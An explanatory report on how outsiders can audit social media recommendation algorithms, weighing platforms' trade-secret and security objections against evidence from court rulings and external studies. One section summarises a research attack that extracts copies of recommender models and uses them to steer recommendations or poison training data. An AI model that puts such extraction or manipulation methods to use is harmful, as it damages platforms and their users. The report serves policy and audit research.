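# Outside auditors' access to recommendation algorithms, and platforms' claims to secrecy and security

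## How a recommender works and what an auditor can be given

A recommender system is the software and trained models that pick and order the posts or videos a social media user sees. Recommender systems produce Facebook's feed, TikTok's For You page and the suggestions beside a YouTube video. The companies that run them claim, for instance, that a feed does not push self-harm videos at teenagers, or that it treats political parties alike. Regulators, researchers, journalists and courts have looked for ways to check such claims independently.

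In the European Union, this checking has a legal basis in the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires services with at least 45 million monthly users there to assess and reduce the risks they create for elections, public health and minors, among other things. The law names the design of the recommender as a factor in those risks (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026, *A Code-Level Audit of X*). Companies tend to object that deep access would reveal trade secrets or show manipulators how to game the feed. How much access an outside auditor needs depends partly on how these systems work.

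### From a pool of posts to a feed

A platform hosts far more material than any model could score in the moment after a user opens the app, so the recommender works in stages. It first gathers candidates by quick, rough methods. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) gives the usual number as a few hundred. X gathers around 1,700, some from accounts the user follows and the rest from accounts they don't.

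The system then ranks the candidates. Machine-learning models estimate how the user would react to each one, and the system turns those estimates into a score. Filters remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that carry a safety flag. Filtering can happen at different stages. X filters both before and after ranking, while *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) puts automated moderation first, since a post that fails a check at upload may never become a candidate.

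Last, the system assembles the feed. It spaces out posts by the same author, varies the topics and inserts advertisements. A company can also intervene by hand at this point. A Knight First Amendment Institute comparison of five platforms' feeds cites leaked TikTok documents that describe "heating", in which the company pushes chosen videos into the For You feed until they reach a set number of views.

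A user who doesn't see a post therefore can't tell whether the system never retrieved it, a filter removed it, or it scored too low for the user to scroll down to it.

### The score

On most large platforms the core of ranking is a weighted sum. For a user *u* and a post *p*:

score(*u*, *p*) = w₁ × P₁(*u*, *p*) + w₂ × P₂(*u*, *p*) + … + wₙ × Pₙ(*u*, *p*)

Each P is a model's estimate of the probability of one reaction, such as a like, a reply or a report. Each w is a ranking weight, which sets how much that reaction counts. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" score, introduced in 2018, had this form, with weights that staff set by hand and an adjustment for how close the user was to the poster. X rewrote its system around a transformer derived from its Grok language model, but its description of the 2026 code still gives the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements.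 YouTube is a partial exception because it predicts how long someone will watch and how much they will value watching.

A hypothetical example shows why the weights matter so much. Suppose a user has a 0.10 chance of liking post A and a 0.01 chance of replying to it, and a 0.04 chance of liking post B and a 0.03 chance of replying to it.

| Weight on a like | Weight on a reply | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
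|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07 | A |
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34 | B |

B overtakes A once a reply counts more than three times as much as a like. By default, the code that X published in 2025 multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply. If both apply to B, its score falls from 0.34 to about 0.19 and A ranks first again. The same program can produce all three results, depending on its settings.

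An auditor cannot work out the ranking order from code without the weights. The weights are usually stored outside the code, in the production configuration, which holds the settings the live service runs with. These settings can differ from the defaults written in the program. For example, X's 2025 release lists thirty ranking weights, all with a default of zero. A platform may also use several production configurations at once, because platforms run experiments that give different groups of users different values. An auditor who requests the weights should therefore specify which users and which date the request covers.

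The probabilities raise the same difficulty because trained models produce them. A reader who has the program but not the models cannot work out where the 0.10 or the 0.03 came from.

### What a company can hand over

"Access to the algorithm" can therefore mean several quite different things.

| Item | What an auditor can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Which steps exist, and how they connect | The values they run with |
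| Trained models | How a prediction moves when one input changes, such as the author's paid badge | How much that prediction counts in the score |
| Weights and settings | Which reactions the company rewards; which parts are on | How users respond |
| Logs | What the service showed, and to whom | What people would have seen under other settings |
| Experiment results | What a change did to the behaviour the company measured | Anything the company did not test |
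| Internal documents | What staff knew, proposed and decided | Whether the document still describes the system |
| Staff | What a label means, which code is dead | Whether the answer is complete |

In practice, outsiders get these items in bundles, at four levels of access. Black-box testing means studying the system only through its inputs and outputs. On social platforms, auditors usually do this by running sock-puppet accounts that imitate users and recording what the service recommends, though some ask real users to donate their data instead. Access to logged data covers the platform's records of what it showed to whom and of its internal experiments. Source-code access is permission to read the program, and whether it includes the models and settings matters a great deal. In-house access means that outsiders work with the company's staff, data and experiments under an agreement.

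These kinds of access don't quite form a hierarchy in which each includes everything below it. Somebody reading code in a locked room may learn less about what teenagers see than somebody with a month of logs. The code reader, unlike a tester using a sock puppet account, also needs proof of deployment match, meaning that the code they were shown is the code the live service runs.

### Is testing from outside enough?

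*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for deeper access. It considers AI systems of all kinds, especially language models, and classifies access a little differently. White-box access lets auditors examine the model itself, including its learned parameters and internal activity, and grey-box access lets them examine part of that. "Outside-the-box" access covers source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and findings from the company's own tests.

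Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box tests, first because there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. Auditors have to guess which inputs are interesting, and they miss failures elsewhere. A finite set of queries can reveal failures but cannot, without further assumptions, rule them out. Testers also cannot study the system's parts separately, such as a filter and the model behind it, which for a recommender is the missing-post problem again. Casper and colleagues add that the results depend on how the tester designed the inputs, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

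Casper and colleagues argue that contextual information helps auditors decide where to look. An auditor who has read the company's internal evaluations can concentrate on what the company left untested. Documents about methods can expose shortcuts, or the reasons why developers chose one design over another. To address the worry about leaks, Casper and colleagues propose safeguards that other industries already use in some form: remote interfaces that let an auditor run analyses without copying the model, secure rooms on company premises, and confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors. They also want every audit to state what access the auditor had, because readers otherwise cannot tell how much weight to give a clean result. They concede that deep access does not by itself make an audit rigorous.

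Almost all of the argument about context applies to feeds, but the white-box evidence applies less well. Much of that evidence concerns attacks on image and language models, and engineers compute these attacks from the models' internals. Whether a feed favours paying accounts is a very different kind of question.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, warn that an auditor can hold a good deal of privileged information and still not know what the system does. The same training data, training procedure or architecture can produce many models, which may differ in accuracy, fairness or almost anything else. Only access to the trained model provides evidence about the system people actually use. Cen and Alur therefore conclude that every auditor should get at least black-box access. They add that such access exposes little of the company's technology, and that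 the same test still works after engineers change the model.

The two positions are closer than they seem. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests don't reveal developers' intentions or whether they followed good practice, and that auditors often need more than black-box access. They disagree with Casper and colleagues mainly about what access auditors should get by default, since they think access to the entire pipeline is often unnecessary.

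Their argument is weaker for recommenders because it depends on the auditor being able to give the model any input and see the output. An ordinary account on a social platform does not allow that. The auditor cannot request the score of a chosen post for a chosen user, and sees only the posts that passed every stage of the recommender, from a pool that keeps changing. Meßmer and Degeling also warn that some recommenders may detect sock puppets and treat them differently. Evidence from a sock puppet does come from the real service, but it shows how the service treats an unusual account.

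Logged data partly fixes this, but its quality matters as much as permission to see it. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two prediction models, one for repeat offending and one for healthcare coverage. They gave the auditor either summary statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. The auditor only had to compare how the model treated different demographic groups, which is about as simple as an audit gets. Even so, common ways of trimming and anonymising the individual records sharply raised the audit's error rates. Neither model ranks posts, so the size of the effect may be different for feeds, but a platform that strips its logs before giving them to researchers runs the same risk of misleading them.

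### Matching the evidence to the claim

Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test. Once the parties have agreed on the hypothesis and an acceptable error rate, they can determine how much access the auditor needs. For a recommender, the hypothesis is a claim the company has made, and safety claims fall into four kinds.

Some claims are about whether a mechanism exists. Source code can support a claim that one does, such as "We filter out violent posts." X's published code contains four filters that act on Grok's labels for gore, adult content, spam and violence. Claims that a mechanism does not exist are much harder to support. Bekavac and Mayer found that nothing in the release uses Grok's label for a post's political leaning to rank it, which agrees with a comment in the code, but services outside the release can also read the label. A trained model can also behave in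 ways that no programmer wrote down. X's ranking model takes the paid badge of a post's author as an input, so it could have learned to favour or disfavour paying users even if the code contained no explicit boost for them. To rule that out, an auditor needs the model, or at least the ability to change that input and see how the score changes.

Bekavac and Mayer distinguish features that exist in a recommender's pipeline from features that act on its recommendations. X's four Grok filters, for example, are in the published code but off by default. To find out whether they run on the live service, an auditor needs either the production configuration, with evidence that it matches what is deployed, or logs of which steps ran. Sometimes a simple outside test can answer part of the question. The DSA requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of the recommender that does not rely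 on profiling the user. An auditor with a test account can confirm in a minute that this option exists, but checking whether it ignores the user's profile requires inside access or a lot of careful testing.

Code alone cannot establish claims about effects, such as a claim that a change to the feed halved the number of self-harm videos teenagers saw. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* illustrates this with the boost that Twitter's 2023 code gave to paying subscribers. Multiplying a score by four does not multiply an author's audience by four, because reach depends on how users react and how the system responds to those reactions. Only Twitter could know how much the boost increased an author's audience, and only if it had run an experiment to measure it.

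Companies do run such experiments. Twitter kept a control group of users off its algorithmic timeline, compared them with everyone else, and found that in six of the seven countries it studied, the algorithm amplified posts from the mainstream right more than posts from the mainstream left. This is strong evidence of an effect, but as Meßmer and Degeling observe, the experiment did not explain why the effect occurred. They also caution against inferring harm from exposure. Logs can show that a feed served many videos about depression, but finding out whether the viewers' mental health suffered takes surveys or psychological research on the viewers.

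Claims about what a company knew need another kind of evidence. Around 2017, Facebook began to count an emoji reaction five times as much as a like. Its data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. An auditor using sock puppets might have detected angry posts rising in the feed, and an auditor with access to the settings would have seen the factor of five. Neither method could have shown what anyone at Facebook had concluded about the weighting. That matters because, as Cen and Alur note, blame under much of US law depends partly on intent. By their account, Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021.

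## What secrecy protects: trade-secret law and the security arguments

Trade secrecy and security are separate objections to deep access, and a piece of information can support one without supporting the other. For example, knowing how many posts per hour will make a spam filter lock an account may help a spammer a great deal, even if it is of little use to a rival company.

### What counts as a trade secret

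The EU's test is in *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually known as the Trade Secrets Directive. Information has to meet three conditions:

- It is secret, meaning that people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it.
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- Whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

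A trade secret can be a combination of known parts. Engineers in the industry know that feeds weigh likes against replies, but the specific weights one company uses can still be secret.

It can be hard for a platform to show that information has the commercial value a trade secret requires, because that value has to come from the secrecy. Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš (2025), in *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen*, an expert opinion for a Dutch lawsuit against X, point out that spending time and money on information and keeping it private is not enough. They doubt that a printout of one user's moderation history qualifies, because no competitor could use it. Ranking weights that a company has tuned through years of experiments would qualify much more easily.

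US law is similar. The main federal statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, protects information if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

In both systems, a trade secret gives its owner less protection than a patent would. Anyone may discover the same thing independently, and the Trade Secrets Directive allows people to observe, study and test a product that is available to the public. An auditor who uses sock-puppet accounts to work out that an algorithm weights replies more than likes has not stolen a secret. But they may have broken the platform's terms of service, and the directive lets contracts restrict reverse engineering unless another law forbids the restriction.

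### Disclosure to authorities and in the public interest

Trade-secret law does not override laws that require disclosure. Under the EU Trade Secrets Directive, companies must still follow rules that require them to give information to authorities or the public for reasons of public interest, and obtaining a secret is lawful where EU or national law requires or allows it. The preamble gives statutory audits as an example.

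The DSA gives regulators more access to recommendation algorithms than it gives the public. According to the law firm Freshfields, in *DSA decoded # 10* (2026), platforms must publish the main parameters of their recommenders but need not list every parameter or say how they weight each one. The European Commission can order a very large platform to provide access to its algorithms and explain them. Edelson, Graef and Lancieri (2023), in *Access to Data and Algorithms*, likewise conclude that companies have much less room to invoke trade secrets against a regulator than against another private party. Google, TikTok, and the British and French media regulators supported their project.

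The directive also protects some people who disclose secrets without being ordered to. Courts must dismiss a company's claim against someone who revealed misconduct or illegal activity to protect the general public interest, or who was exercising freedom of expression. This helps whistleblowers and journalists more than auditors, who usually need access before they can know whether anything is wrong. The US statute is narrower. It gives immunity to a person who reports a suspected violation in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but has no general exception for telling the public.

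### Why an audit need not destroy the secret

Suppose a platform shows its ranking weights to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Rival companies still do not know the weights, so the weights remain secret and keep their value. The agreement is one of the reasonable steps that trade-secret law requires a company to take to protect its secrets. If the auditor passes the weights on, the platform can sue.

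If the platform posts the same numbers on a public website, anyone in the industry can read them and they permanently stop being a trade secret. The directive's preamble says that unlawful publication could have "devastating effects" for this reason, and that courts should not enforce a ban on using public information if the defendant did not cause it to become public. A platform whose auditor leaked its weights might therefore be unable to stop an innocent rival from using them. It could claim damages from the auditor, but a university researcher probably could not pay for a loss of that size.

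The risk a platform can reasonably fear from a confidential audit is a leak. Its likelihood depends on how many people see the material, what they can take away, and what happens to them if they disclose it. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes confidentiality duties on auditors and regulators, and courts can issue secrecy orders in litigation.

Edelson and colleagues propose that, in disputes over particular requests, the data should fit the purpose of the law behind the request, go no further than that purpose requires, and be shared in the least intrusive way that works. They say the company should explain in detail what harm it expects and on what conditions it could grant access. The DSA has a procedure of this kind, in which a platform can ask for changes to a researcher's request. Edelson and colleagues accept that some conflicts will have no compromise and that refusing access will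 sometimes be right.

### Who decides whether a secret outweighs an explanation

The company that claims secrecy is often the only party that has seen the information. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a mobile phone contract.

An Austrian phone operator refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. CK invoked the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Dun & Bradstreet had given her a score and told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more.

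The information also showed clear signs of being wrong. The score Dun & Bradstreet sent CK showed very good credit, but the profiling behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she would need the mathematical formula and the value it gave her on each factor. To check the answer, she would also need a list of scores the same rule had produced over the surrounding year.

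The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. Sending her an algorithm or a detailed account of every step would not be, because neither is concise and intelligible.

The Court held that a company which thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the individual receives. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR because the interests must be weighed case by case.

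Such an explanation may leave the valuable part of the secret undisclosed. Irion and colleagues cite an August 2025 decision in which Austria's highest administrative court saw no reason why the required explanation would necessarily disclose the company's general scoring formula.

### How far the ruling reaches

The right has serious limits as a way of auditing feeds. It belongs to the individual whom a decision concerns, so it doesn't give a researcher a view of the whole system. It also covers only fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A refusal of credit can qualify, but it is doubtful that the order in which a feed shows videos ever could.

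It reaches beyond credit scoring, and the best evidence is the lawsuit for which Irion and colleagues wrote. In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and PhD student, posted a link to a news story about criticism of EU plans against child sexual abuse material. The post contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's automated detection flagged it, and his account and posts temporarily disappeared from search without X telling him.

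*District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024) describes the first rulings in his favour, which found that X had breached both the DSA and the GDPR. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the court ordered X to explain the factors behind the automated decision, along with its "reputation scores" and labels, and set a penalty of €4,000 per day of delay. X then released notes from Guano, its internal record of moderation actions, with large parts blacked out.

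In April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the unredacted notes itself and went through them section by section, as ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) recounts. X had argued that the notes would expose its moderation, spam-filter and advertising systems. The court mostly disagreed:

| What X wanted to withhold | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| Labels for sensitive content | Disclose: X could not say how showing them to this user would help anyone evade its systems |
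| Advertising labels | Disclose: they showed a level of reliability, not the logic behind it |
| Spam-filter labels | Disclose: there were few, some were out of date, and X had not shown a concrete risk |
| Account-security data | Disclose: it differed little from what Mekić already knew |
| Exact times of automated actions | Withhold: people who run bots could exploit the system's response speed; the date is enough |
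| Names of staff | Withhold: this is other people's personal data |

A Belgian court has also applied this right in a case against Meta. BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* reports that, in another dispute over hidden content, the court in Ghent found that Meta had breached the GDPR by failing to explain the logic of its automated decisions.

Both disputes were about restrictions on a particular account, and neither settles whether the same right covers ordinary ranking. The Amsterdam procedure would be easier to apply to an audit than the right itself. Under that procedure, an independent person reads the disputed material, and the company has to name a concrete harm for each item it wants to hide.

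### Spammers who game the ranking

X has cited security as a reason for withholding its ranking weights. The worry is that people who know how a system scores posts will manufacture posts that score well, and such people do exist. X's own figures, which Irion and colleagues quote, show about 4.5 million moderation actions under its terms of service in the Netherlands between October 2024 and March 2025, about 97% of them automated actions against spam and platform manipulation.

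But spammers already learn by trial and error. They can run many accounts, vary what they post and keep what works. Earlier researchers had some success on YouTube, Amazon and Google Search by inserting fake views into users' histories, using only simple rules of thumb and no knowledge of the models. Secrecy is still somewhat useful because it makes this kind of manipulation slower and more expensive, but it doesn't prevent it.

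How much disclosure would help a spammer depends on the type of information. A spammer who learns that a reply counts ten times as much as a like still has to obtain replies and get any fake ones past the filters. Learning that an account locks at fifty posts an hour is more useful, because the spammer can avoid the lock by stopping at forty-nine.

X argued in the Mekić case that people could combine its notes with the text of posts to reconstruct what triggers its filters. Irion and colleagues answer that the notes record results, not detection rules, and that nobody would be surprised to learn that X watches for the word in Mekić's post. They accept that the risk grows as requests seek more detail about how decisions are made. But keeping a filter's rules secret from spammers also hides its mistakes from the people it affects. Irion and colleagues point out that X's safeguards had failed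 to spare a legitimate post, a fault Mekić discovered only because other people told him his account was hard to find.

### Attackers who look for software flaws

An attacker with the source code can search it for programming errors, such as a missing check that would let them crash the service or access private data. This concern is reasonable for code in general, but there is little public evidence on how much it matters for recommendation algorithms.

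The size of the risk depends first on which code the auditor needs. Someone checking how a feed ranks posts has little reason to read the code that handles passwords, payments or private messages. Letting an auditor read the ranking code on the company's own machine adds one reader to the employees who already have access, while publishing the code makes it available to any attacker. X has nonetheless published a good deal of its recommender code, so at least one large platform has judged the risk tolerable for the parts it released.

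Outside reviewers may find flaws that staff have missed, and a flaw, unlike a leaked dataset, can be repaired once someone reports it. That favours some outside review even on security grounds. But if a company publishes its code first, attackers could exploit flaws before it fixes them, so a confidential review before any publication makes more sense.

### Rivals and attackers who copy the model

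An outsider can copy a trained model without breaking into anything. In model extraction, someone sends a model many inputs, records the outputs and trains a second model to imitate them.

In *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (2021), Yue, He and colleagues tested model extraction on recommenders that predict which item a person will choose next. They trained three standard kinds of model on public data about films (MovieLens), games (Steam) and beauty products (Amazon). Their simulated attacker had no access to the training data or the models' weights, and didn't know which items were popular. In the main test, the attacker did know what kind of model was under attack.

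The attack used the recommender's own output to generate synthetic user histories. The attacker started a history with a random item, asked for recommendations, added one of them to the history and asked again. After enough rounds, the history resembled a real user's. Yue and colleagues generated 5,000 such histories and trained a copy to rank the hundred items recommended at each step in the same order as the original.

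The copies were about as accurate as the originals but often recommended different things. Accuracy was measured as how often the item a user chose next ranked in the top ten of 101 candidates. On average, the copies scored about 94.5% as high as the originals, but only 57% of the items in a copy's top ten were also in the original's. This overlap ranged from 75% for one film model to 29% for one beauty model, whose training data was much sparser. Accuracy would matter more to a rival, while overlap would matter more to an attacker who wants to predict and manipulate the original.

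Yue and colleagues then used the copies to work out which items to add to a user's history so that the original model would recommend a chosen item. Across the Steam models, the chosen item's average ranking score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.07 to 0.38. The team also ran the attack using the original model itself, which gives a rough measure of how much protection secrecy provided. For one kind of model, the attack built from the copy was 94.8% as effective as the attack built from the original on films, 66.2% on games and 55.6% on beauty products. Hiding the model therefore gave almost no protection on films but cut the attack's effect by over two fifths on beauty products.

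A live social feed would be harder to copy. The laboratory attacker could submit any history and get back a hundred ranked items from a fixed catalogue. An ordinary account can't submit arbitrary histories or get back such a list, and new posts arrive constantly. Counting 5,000 queries also understates the effort, because each history counted as one query but produced a new list at every step. The film histories ran to 200 items, so 5,000 queries could produce close to a million lists.

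Changing a real user's history would also require something like malware on their device. Yue and colleagues tested an attack without malware, in which fake users numbering 1% of the real ones polluted the data used for retraining. The results varied widely, with popular films' scores rising from 0.202 to 0.205 on one model and from 0.217 to 0.351 on another.

Even so, a copy would be useful to an attacker. *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2023) describes extraction as more practical than other black-box attacks, and notes that an attacker can prepare almost any attack on the copy and then use it on the original. Researchers are still developing the technique. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) cites an extraction method that uses large language models.

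Casper and colleagues proposed remote interfaces so that auditors could study a model without copying it. But an interface that accepts any user history and returns a ranked list also provides the access needed to extract the model, which means training a copy on its outputs. A company offering such an interface would want to verify who is using it, record their queries and limit how many they can make.

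### Leaks of users' data

Source code and ranking weights contain almost no information about individual users, so this argument hardly applies to them. It applies strongly to logs, since a record of what someone watched can reveal their health, sexuality or politics. Trained models fall in between. The same 2026 paper cites research on membership inference against recommenders, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a model's training data included a particular person's data.

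Even a regulator's demand for information can be too broad. Edelson and colleagues describe a 2020 dispute in which the European Commission demanded internal documents from Facebook for a competition case. Some contained employees' medical information and private correspondence from times of great distress. The EU's General Court thought Facebook's objection that the demand was too broad did not appear unfounded.

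Removing personal details to protect privacy can ruin an audit, as Zaccour and colleagues found. Similarly, in the CK case, the Vienna court's expert thought CK could verify her own score only by comparing it with other people's. The Court of Justice treated third parties' data as it treated trade secrets, and required the company to give such data to an authority or court that could examine it on CK's behalf. In the same way, auditors can work with detailed records inside a secure environment and take away only aggregate results.

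### What has the strongest claim to secrecy

The case for keeping information from the public is strongest for abuse-detection thresholds, the words and patterns that currently trigger a filter, and the speed at which the filter responds. These work partly because the people they are meant to catch don't know them. A company can change them after a leak, but the new values may catch fewer spammers or more innocent users. The case is weaker for older information, as X found when it tried to withhold old spam labels.

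Users' logs and complete trained models need protection because nobody can recall a copy once it leaks. Ranking weights have a good claim to protection as trade secrets but a weaker one on security grounds, especially if the company changes them often. The existence of a filter, the main signals in a feed and the labels on a user's own account have the weakest claim to secrecy, and the DSA already requires platforms to publish some of this information.

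None of these items has to be secret from everyone. Publishing a spam threshold would help spammers, but an auditor bound to confidentiality could read it, test it against logged posts and report how many lawful posts the filter hides, without revealing the threshold.

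## Testing from outside, without the platform's help

An outsider can learn a good deal about a feed by recording what it contains, without seeing any of the platform's secrets. Researchers do this with artificial accounts, automatic collection of public posts, and feeds that users donate. Some also change the feed inside a volunteer's browser. Artificial accounts give the auditor the most control but are the least like real users.

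### Artificial accounts

An auditor who uses sock-puppet accounts controls what the recommender can learn about each user. The auditor chooses whom each account follows, what it clicks and when it logs in, and can therefore make two accounts differ in only one respect. If their feeds then differ more than chance would explain, the recommender has probably responded to that difference.

Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, used this method on X around the US presidential election. They ran 120 accounts, in four groups of 30, from 2 October to 19 November 2024. Left-leaning accounts followed ten left-leaning news outlets and four Democratic politicians or party accounts. Right-leaning accounts followed the Republican equivalents, balanced accounts followed a mixture, and neutral accounts followed nobody. A program read each account's For You feed four times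 a day and collected 9.79 million posts.

The team looked at posts from authors the accounts did not follow, and gave more weight to posts near the top of the feed. Among the 20 authors that neutral accounts saw most, right-leaning authors had 30% of the exposure and left-leaning authors had 13%. Among the top 100, the shares were 31% and 21%. The partisan accounts mostly saw their own side. Authors whom X amplified to left-leaning accounts got about 37% more exposure in those accounts' feeds than in the balanced accounts' feeds. For right-leaning accounts, the increase was about 30%.

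Ye and colleagues kept these accounts from liking, answering or clicking on anything, because each account's clicks would have changed its feed in a different way. The results describe what X showed to someone who followed a handful of political accounts, or none, and reacted to nothing. Real users provide the ranking models with much more data. The study also couldn't measure the pool of posts X chose from, so it can't rule out that right-leaning authors simply posted more that month or attracted more reactions.

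### Scraping and donated feeds

Scraping means collecting public posts with a program. The auditor controls which posts enter the sample, for example by searching for certain words or authors, and can gather far more than a person could read. But a public post doesn't show whose feeds it appeared in, so scraping can show that hateful posts are on a platform and how many likes they have, but not that the recommender showed them to anyone.

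Volunteers can donate records of what their own feeds contained, usually through a browser extension. These records come from real accounts with years of activity. But the auditor controls much less than with accounts created for testing, and people who agree to install research software may not be typical users.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated both sets, mixed together in random order. The study compared each person's engagement feed with their own chronological feed, so differences between people could not explain the results. The table gives the differences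 in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely ratings varied in the chronological feed.

| What participants rated | Engagement ranking, compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 SD (worse) |
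| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

The last row is the hardest to reconcile with a company's claim that its feed gives people what they want. But when Milli and colleagues reordered the same tweets by what participants said they wanted, the feed became less hostile mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side.

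The study covered a single moment, and the ratings measured immediate reactions, not lasting ones. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. A later study of 715 X users had broadly similar results. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the study found X more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's stated values than posts that matched them.

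Milli and colleagues got the chronological tweets through Twitter's API, an official interface for programs. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) explains that researchers studied Twitter so often because of what its API offered, and that X no longer offers the same access. Auditors now rely more on what they can read in a browser.

### Experiments on real users

To learn how a feed changes the people who read it, researchers have to assign people to different feeds at random, rather than just compare two feeds. A browser extension lets them do this without the platform's agreement. It intercepts posts before they reach the screen, sends them to the researchers' server and displays them in a new order.

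Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tried this with 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. A large language model marked posts that combined several kinds of partisan hostility or antidemocratic sentiment. After three days of ordinary use, the extension changed some participants' feeds for a week. In an experiment with 727 people, it moved the marked posts far down the feed for a randomly chosen group. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, it added more such posts.

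Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer marked posts ended 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more ended 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be fairly weak evidence, but the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the team had predicted. About three quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

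An extension can reorder only the posts the platform has already sent. To add hostile posts, Piccardi and colleagues had to take them from other participants' feeds. Their extension worked on X's website but not in its phone app. The experiment measured how such posts affect readers, but not how strongly X's algorithm promotes them.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used the same technique on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. They tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 election. On average, the alternatives lowered an index of hostility between parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. That is a very small change, though participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones.

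*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) is probably the strongest outside study of 2026 for an auditor, because it tested X's own ranking on real users. It relied on a switch that X already offered between the algorithmic "For you" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. In the summer of 2023, the team randomly assigned US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study.

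Turning the algorithm on for people who had started on the chronological feed moved their views on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off for people who had started with it on made no detectable difference to their political views. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

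Feeds donated by several hundred participants suggest why. An extension captured the first 100 posts they saw under each setting. Conservative posts were 2.9 percentage points more common in the algorithmic feed and liberal posts 1.0 point more common, while posts from news organisations were 15.5 points less common. People whom the researchers had switched to the algorithmic feed also became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would keep appearing even in a chronological feed. If that explanation is right, an audit that only turns the algorithm off can miss an effect the algorithm has already had.

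The study's political result comes from about 1,200 people who had started on the chronological feed, and people who choose that feed may react differently from others. For most participants, their own report was the only evidence that they had stayed on the assigned feed. X has also rewritten its recommender since 2023, so the result does not describe today's feed.

### How many recommendations an auditor has to see

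Gauthier and colleagues studied political posts, which made up about half of what their participants saw. Many safety claims concern rare events, which are much harder to test.

Suppose that 1 recommendation in 1,000 is harmful and that an auditor draws recommendations at random. Each draw has a 0.999 chance of being harmless, so the chance that *n* draws are all harmless is 0.999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful recommendation, the auditor needs

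0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

or about 3,000 independent draws. With 1,000 draws the chance is only 63%. An auditor who sees nothing harmful in 3,000 draws can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but on a service that makes a billion recommendations a day, that could still mean almost a million harmful ones.

Measuring the rate takes many more draws than finding one example. Estimating a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within about 20% takes roughly 100,000 draws. If the company claims to have halved that rate to 1 in 2,000, an auditor needs about 47,000 draws before the change and 47,000 after it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

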